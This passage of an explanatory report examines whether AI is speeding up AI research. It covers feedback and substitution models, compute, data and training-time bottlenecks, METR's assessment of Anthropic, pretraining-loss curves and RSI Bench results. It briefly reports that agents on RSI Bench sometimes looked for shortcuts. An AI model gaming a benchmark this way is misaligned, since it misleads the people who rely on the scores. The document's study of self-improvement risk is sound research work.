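Compounding ends at *x* = 1/3. Beyond that point, AI still helps with research, but not enough to make up for the added difficulty. A scientific breakthrough could restart compounding. If a breakthrough raised the limit from 1 to 2 when *x* was 1/3, hardness would fall from 3 to 1.2 and the reproduction number would rise to 2.5.

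The delay τ between an improvement and its effect on later research limits how fast an extra gain can grow. The maximum rate is the natural logarithm of the reproduction number divided by τ. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, this is

ln(1.5)/0.5 = 0.81 per year

At this rate, an extra gain becomes 1.5 times as large every six months, or 2.25 times as large in a year. Doing more research each month can bring a company closer to the maximum, but only a shorter delay or a higher reproduction number can raise the maximum.

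The reproduction number can also exceed 1 for a group of companies when it is below 1 for each of them. Suppose each improvement at one company leads to 0.7 further improvements of the same size there and 0.4 at a rival, and the rival's improvements have the same effects in reverse. Each improvement then leads to 1.1 more in total, so gains compound across the two companies, although neither could sustain compounding alone.

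These numbers illustrate how the model works. Burtsev did not estimate feedback or hardness from data, and nobody yet has good measurements of either.

### Why fast progress proves little

The reproduction number does not depend on the pace of research. A company that doubles its pace gets the benefits of better AI sooner, but it also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Fast progress is therefore not enough to show that improvements are compounding, because a company with a reproduction number of 0.5 can still progress very fast as long as it keeps adding people and chips.

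Improvements can also compound too slowly for any benchmark to detect. In Burtsev's reference scenario, research without feedback would take 24 years to reach *x* = 0.5. At that pace, a reproduction number of 1.5 makes an extra gain grow by only about 4% a year at first.

Feedback can also speed up progress substantially without reaching the threshold for compounding. In one of his simulations, the reproduction number stayed below 1 throughout, yet feedback cut the time to reach *x* = 0.8 from 96 years to 74. With stronger feedback, the reproduction number rose a little above 1 and fell back before *x* reached 0.5, and the time fell to 25 years. The lead gained during that brief period lasted after compounding stopped.

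### How far one input can replace another

The elasticities in these conditions can fall as AI labour becomes plentiful while other research inputs stay scarce. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level models cost the same to run as today's models, OpenAI would have enough computing power to do the work of about 20 million researchers. Whether that much labour would speed up research depends on how well it could replace the other inputs.

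Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, here called *s*. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by *s* per cent. For research compute *K* and labour *L* with equal weights, a standard formula for research effort is

R = [½K^((s−1)/s) + ½L^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

The table shows what happens when labour grows and compute stays the same. For *s* = 1, the formula becomes the square root of K · L.

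| Growth in labour | Research effort, s = 0.5 | Research effort, s = 1 | Research effort, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 100-fold | 1.98-fold | 10-fold | 30-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0-fold | 32-fold | 266-fold |

When *s* is below 1, scarce compute sets a ceiling that no amount of labour can break through.

### Experimental compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated *s* from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave an *s* of 2.58, which means labour and compute replace each other easily.

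They then assumed that research depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. This assumption accounts for each experiment becoming more expensive as those models grew, and it lowered the estimate of *s* to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *s* is zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments. With *s* below 1, progress could accelerate without more compute only if research became easier as it advanced, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

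The data can't show which assumption is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This fixed ratio especially weakens the second estimate because it keeps the number of large experiments constant.

Compute could be a bottleneck because ideas that work in small models may fail in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements have helped mainly at large scale, so better algorithms might add little if training compute stopped growing. But researchers may have found those algorithms because they expected more compute, and might look for different ones if compute ran short. Researchers can already use very small experiments to predict some results, and better AI might improve those predictions or choose more informative experiments.

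Revenue can also relieve the shortage, because better models bring in money that buys chips for the next round. Cunningham and colleagues add this path to their condition in the same way as the others, so a research loop below the threshold could pass it with the help of revenue. This path is slower, because chip factories and data centres take years to build.

### Human judgement

AI may be able to do many research tasks but not those that require judgement, such as choosing which problem to work on. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones finds that AI's effect on a field depends on what share of the tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are.

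*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) turns these ideas into two conditions. Unlimited AI labour can multiply research output by at most h^(−1/(1−s)), where *h* is the share of tasks that only people can do and *s* now measures substitution between tasks.

| Share of tasks only people can do | Ceiling with no substitution between tasks | Ceiling with s = 0.61 |
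|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 6-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold | 366-fold |

AI must therefore take over human tasks fast enough to keep raising the ceiling. It must also become more efficient, because otherwise a fixed stock of chips is spread across more and more tasks. Fast progress on one can't make up for slow progress on the other.

Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that has to exceed 1. Efficiency has grown by about 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, and research staff by 0.86, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07 (95% range 0.45 to 2.52). The return for taking over human tasks is 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22). Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading that as a probability because the inputs are too uncertain. Progress never accelerated in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it accelerated in 85% of those in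 the fastest fifth.

The higher return suggests that human tasks are not the main obstacle, but it depends on a generous assumption. Tadepalli infers the share of automated work from METR's time horizons by assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the remaining human work. A short decision that takes good judgement would count as automated even if AI made it badly.

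METR's work on NanoGPT, a small language model, gives some reason for caution about expecting improvements to compound. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI agents found cheap ways to speed up the model's training, but their progress more or less stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Returns to spending on human researchers fell much more slowly.

Progress could also speed up briefly and then stall if AI can improve some parts of training but not others. Suppose training has two necessary parts, each requiring 50 units of resources, and AI reduces one of them from 50 units to 5. The total falls from 100 to 55, but further improvements to that part can't bring the total below 50. Progress would look self-sustaining until the unimproved part made up most of the total.

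### Data

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028, internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. Some researchers argue that much apparent algorithmic progress comes from better data. If so, more AI labour will help only to the extent that it can produce such data.

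Compute and AI labour can replace human data much better in some fields than in others. They can often do so in mathematics and coding, because a model can generate attempts and a program can check them. AI research has some of the same advantages, since an agent can change a training program and measure the result. Biology may need slow and expensive experiments instead.

A self-improvement loop needs only the abilities that improve AI research, and these may accelerate while abilities that depend on scarce data do not. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. An evaluator who saw scores rise quickly in coding and mathematics would still need separate evidence about other work.

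### Training time

Large training runs can take three months or more, and extra researchers can't simply finish them sooner. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) illustrates the effect of this limit with an example in which the first development cycle takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. In theory, infinitely many cycles would fit into 24 months. If no cycle can be shorter than three months, only four fit into that time, and after that there can be at most four a year.

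Even when cycles have a fixed length, capability can still grow faster than exponentially if each cycle brings a large enough gain. But unlike in many of the simpler equations, it can't become infinite in finite time. Ord expects the fastest phase to end when developers can no longer shorten the cycle.

Developers can shorten it by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training run, changing only the model's harness, or finding algorithms that need less training. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much these methods can shorten it.

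Research before and after the training run also takes time, and some of its steps must be done in order. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* therefore adds a limit on parallel work to the usual model. With such a limit, data on the past growth of research teams can't show whether progress would accelerate, because those teams were far smaller than a workforce of millions of AI researchers.

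## Measuring whether AI research is speeding itself up

Whether improvements compound depends on quantities that only AI companies can observe directly, such as how much more research their staff get done with the latest models. In late 2026, several companies and outside evaluators published such measurements, but they measured different things, and some of the results seem to conflict.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

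Between August and October 2026, METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team was not unanimous.

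The benchmark evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's main analysis, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

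Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI would have raised it by about 80% and everything else by about 20%. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more.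 Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the removed evidence includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Davidson (2026) adds in *Updates from METR report* that the redactions cover the details of the non-AI factors and the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but readers can't check that judgement.

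Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and point out where a redaction mattered. It also had limited access, working from records and interviews without using the unreleased models.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

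### Other explanations for the same curve

Compounding would make the pace of progress keep rising, which a doubled rate alone does not show. The AECI scores could also reflect a one-time jump, after which progress returns to its old pace, or a lasting change to a faster but constant pace.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the publicly released models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out because their scores continue along the steeper line. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. Part of the apparent doubling in pace may therefore be a one-time jump. These are informal refits of a few noisy points, which can't rule out either version.

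*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a commenter's running page of posts, responds to METR's findings with a different explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. If coding agents had caused a second acceleration across the industry, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as they did before 2024. Instead, each company has sped up once, so Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

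Other data support the first part of this argument. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that three of four measures of capability had accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models. The fourth, based on coding tasks that allow only five submissions and no outside tools, had not. OpenAI's pace stayed roughly constant after its change in 2024, so if this explanation is right, Anthropic's should too. If it does, late reinforcement learning would account for the benchmark scores without any compounding. But METR relied on more than benchmark scores, and outsiders can't tell whether the redacted evidence would fit this explanation.

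### Pretraining loss

Before reinforcement learning, a model learns to predict the next token, or piece of text, in a very large body of writing and code. Its pretraining loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

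In November 2026, OpenAI published this loss for 13 models, measured on some of its own code that it had held out from training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity was falling by 2% a year and is now falling by 14%. The ratio depends on how the lines are fitted, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

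The change could reflect delayed progress arriving all at once rather than faster research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The fix could have let the company use computing power it already had but lacked a working method for. If two years of delayed progress and six months of new progress all reach the models within six months, the curve will be five times as steep as normal, even though research is no faster. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

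The measurement may also be at fault. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, which affects the loss per token. But that change came with GPT-4o, long before the break in 2026. Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits it had little held-out data. Mowshowitz doubts this explains the result.

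METR has since tried to explain why the capability indexes show no matching break in early 2026. In a 5 December note described by Techkoll, three of its researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example to reason at length. This skill can raise benchmark scores while barely changing the loss, and OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much they relied on it. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it reviews such notes less than its reports.

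Comparisons between individual models show that a more capable model does not always have a lower loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to his figures, as listed in 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 compared with 149. A company's progress could therefore speed up a great deal without any change in its loss curve, as OpenAI's apparently did in 2024.

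Kaplan also published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies used different test data, so the curves aren't directly comparable. Still, the weaker speedup at Anthropic is what one would expect if some of OpenAI's sudden progress came from catching up.

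### Google DeepMind's two statements

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's article "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet". AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

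In late November, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. This is compatible with the October report if AI's help has so far mainly offset the growing difficulty of research, keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. The company may also have changed its assessment between the two statements. A steady index can't distinguish these possibilities, because it doesn't show how fast the models would have improved without AI's help.

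### What agents can do on research tasks

RSI Bench tests what an agent can do alone, whereas METR's assessment measures a company in which people and AI work together. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks, contributed by about 60 AI researchers, that range from choosing training data to making models run more efficiently. For each task, the agent receives a working baseline and up to 12 hours on an H100, a type of data-centre chip. It can run its own experiments and check them with a validation script. A separate system then runs the submission on a hidden test and calculates how much of the gap between the baseline and the best possible score the agent closed.

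GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of 13 models, closed 29.7% of the gap on average, and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. On pretraining tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2%. The agents often stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or looked for shortcuts. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived.

The percentages are measured against a theoretical limit, such as 100% accuracy or a loss of zero. No model can predict ordinary text perfectly, so a loss of zero is impossible in pretraining. If a pretraining task started at a loss of 3.0 and the best researchers could lower it to 2.8, they would score only 6.7%. The pretraining scores may therefore be low partly because of this scoring method, and the announcement gives no human scores for comparison.

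An agent can also speed up research without doing it alone. People can choose the ideas and leave the agent to implement them, so AI could be speeding up research at Anthropic a lot even if models score low on RSI Bench. The benchmark is more useful for comparing models, because the starting point and the budget stay the same. GPT-6 Astra closed 24.9% of the gap, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released about a month later, closed 4.8 percentage points more. HarnessOpt-Bench showed a similar improvement between releases, but neither benchmark measures how much of the improvement came from AI's own research.

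Results on narrower tasks look very different. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small model. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. Self-improvement loops do best on tasks like this one, which have a fixed goal and a result that can be timed.

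### Why eight times more code need not mean eight times more research

The same article reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a July 2026 note, METR's Thomas Kwa worked out what the figure might mean for research. The conclusions are his own, and others at METR disagree with them.

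Suppose that researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding, and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest economic model, which gives coding and other work an elasticity of substitution of 1, an *M*-fold increase in code raises a researcher's output by

U = M^β

If coding took half of researchers' time, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.83, times as much output. The other half of the work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, goes no faster.

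The answer barely changes if coding and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other than this. The table shows Kwa's results for three values of the elasticity *s*.

| *s* | Speed-up in coding needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83-fold |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91-fold |

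When *s* is low, researchers soon have all the code they can use and move to other work. They would produce eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which also frees a lot of time. When *s* is high, they spend most of their day coding, so a smaller speed-up produces the same amount. The two effects nearly cancel out when *M* is close to *e*², or 7.4, so the agreement is partly due to *M* happening to be eight.

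All of this assumes that a line of code is as useful as before. In an earlier METR experiment, developers who could use AI wrote 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines for their tasks. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central figure, which would reduce the real increase in code from 8-fold to 4.4-fold. Some of the new code also does things nobody would have bothered to do by hand. One of Kwa's examples from METR is redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. People may write such code because it has become easy or fun, and they can misjudge whether it helps. Developers in the earlier experiment thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

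Research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. The next table shows how the eightfold increase carries through each step in the simplest model.

| | Every line counts | Allowing for longer code |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8-fold | 4.4-fold |
| Researcher's output | 2.8-fold | 2.1-fold |
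| Pace of research | 1.8-fold | 1.5-fold |

An eightfold increase in code therefore probably corresponds to less than a doubling in the pace of research, consistent with METR's later estimate. The main reason the speedup could be larger is that AI may also help with work other than coding. If it made that work 1.3 times as fast, the increase in the researcher's output in the first column would be 3.22-fold instead of 2.83-fold.

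### How much faster researchers must be working

Cotra asks how much AI must be helping researchers if progress has doubled. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. If each used to contribute half and compute still contributes the same amount, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

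Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and experimental compute has not sped up, the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of labour. Researchers would then have to work 4 to 9 times as fast to make discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates that AI now makes researchers work about 10 times as fast. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of about 12 times.

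The result depends heavily on how much progress has sped up. If the factor is 1.4, as METR found when it included all developers, the same steps give 2.6 to 3.2 instead of 4 to 9. The lower range is close to what Kwa inferred from the code. The staff polls don't settle which range is right, because METR treated them as very loose evidence. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in spring 2026, Redwood Research considered even that very unlikely in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*.

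Cotra then considers what happens if better models speed up researchers further, and those researchers produce better models sooner. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This requires the pace to keep rising, but METR's benchmark data show only one increase. The best argument for expecting more increases is that METR saw no bottleneck ahead.

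### Which parts of the feedback path look stronger

Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, divides the feedback loop into three steps: better models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He asks how much METR's findings should change one's estimate of each step.

He now thinks better models add much more labour than he used to believe, because AI seems to have added a great deal of labour while capability rose by only about two years' worth of ordinary progress. He has changed his mind only slightly about how much extra labour adds to research effort. Progress sped up although training compute did not grow any faster, which counts against the view that extra labour is almost useless without extra compute. But compute could still cap progress at several times today's pace, and a doubling is too small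 to test that. The doubling also doesn't show how much progress depends on algorithms that work only at large scale.

The evidence on how research effort translates into better models depends on what caused the acceleration. If AI did not add much labour, the same amount of effort must now produce more progress, unless hiring or experimental compute also sped up. Hiring is a serious alternative explanation, since dprkay counts two of the 11 researchers quoted by METR as mentioning it.

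Davidson concludes that accelerating progress has become more likely but might still not happen. METR's findings suggest that AI now raises research effort by more than the 9% per index point that Cunningham and colleagues estimated, but they don't show that it has reached the 15% required by the threshold condition.

### Losses and diminishing returns

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert (2026) expects AI to become central to AI research without causing runaway progress. He argues that recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop, in which each model brings larger improvements than the last and nothing is lost along the way. He instead expects friction at every stage, with more repetition and waste as companies add agents and compute. Even small losses can compound quickly. If a gain passes through five stages and each preserves 80% of what reaches it, about a third of the original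 gain remains.

His main example is that agents do well when they optimise a single number, such as a test loss, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging other abilities. The contrast between the 52-fold speed-up on one narrow task and the low scores on RSI Bench fits his view well.

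Anthropic replies that most progress comes from many small steps of trying something and fixing what breaks, which AI already does well, and that AI's judgement is improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models what they would do next. A model acting as judge preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked only moments when researchers had chosen badly, this shows that models are improving but not that they have better judgement than researchers.

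In March 2026, Lambert predicted that progress would look more linear than exponential in hindsight. The AECI scores are consistent with this, since they still fit a straight line, though a steeper one. But a straight line on this index corresponds to exponential growth in the length of tasks AI can complete.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that returns are diminishing and calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That shortfall is larger than the one Cunningham and colleagues found, since their 9% is more than half of the 15% needed. Naam also argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown.

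Fitting curves to past progress is an uncertain way to estimate the loop's strength. The fit averages over years in which AI contributed almost nothing to research, so it will understate a loop that has recently become stronger. Naam also wrote in September, before METR's assessment added scores for Anthropic's unreleased models, and Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration shows up in those scores. METR's own estimates vary from 1.1 to 2.9, so the result can depend heavily on the analyst's choices, which is a problem for both optimists and sceptics. Naam calls for better data and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

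His conclusion could be right even if progress at Anthropic has doubled. In Burtsev's simulations, feedback sped up research substantially without reaching the threshold for compounding.

### What would separate a jump from compounding

The deciding observation is whether the pace of progress rises a second time. According to dprkay, AECI scores now climb by about 29 points a year, so the old pace was about 15 points a year. The table shows three ways progress could continue after a half-year gain of 15 points. In the last column, the pace rises by 20% every half-year.

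| Half-year | Gain after a one-time jump | Gain at a constant faster pace | Gain if the pace keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 15 | 18 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 15 | 21.6 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 15 | 25.9 |

The first row is the same in every case. A jump should become visible fairly soon, because the gains then fall by half. It will take longer to tell a constant pace from a rising one, because METR's current measurements are too imprecise to distinguish 15 points from 18. But by the end of the second year, the totals would be 60 points at a constant pace and about 80 at a rising one.

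If the pace of research does rise, an evaluator would still have to rule out hiring and spending as the cause, including spending on AI agents, which is easy to overlook. According to dprkay, OpenAI's data show that its heaviest users among researchers used about $7,500 of tokens a day in August 2026, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Such spending can temporarily speed up a company's research even if its models stop improving.

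AI companies could get an answer sooner by adapting the swap test for self-improving harnesses, having an old and a new model each try to improve the same training recipe. If the new model found larger improvements, the company would use them to train a successor and repeat the test with it, starting from the original recipe. The successor would have to find even larger improvements, because a single increase could be a one-time jump.
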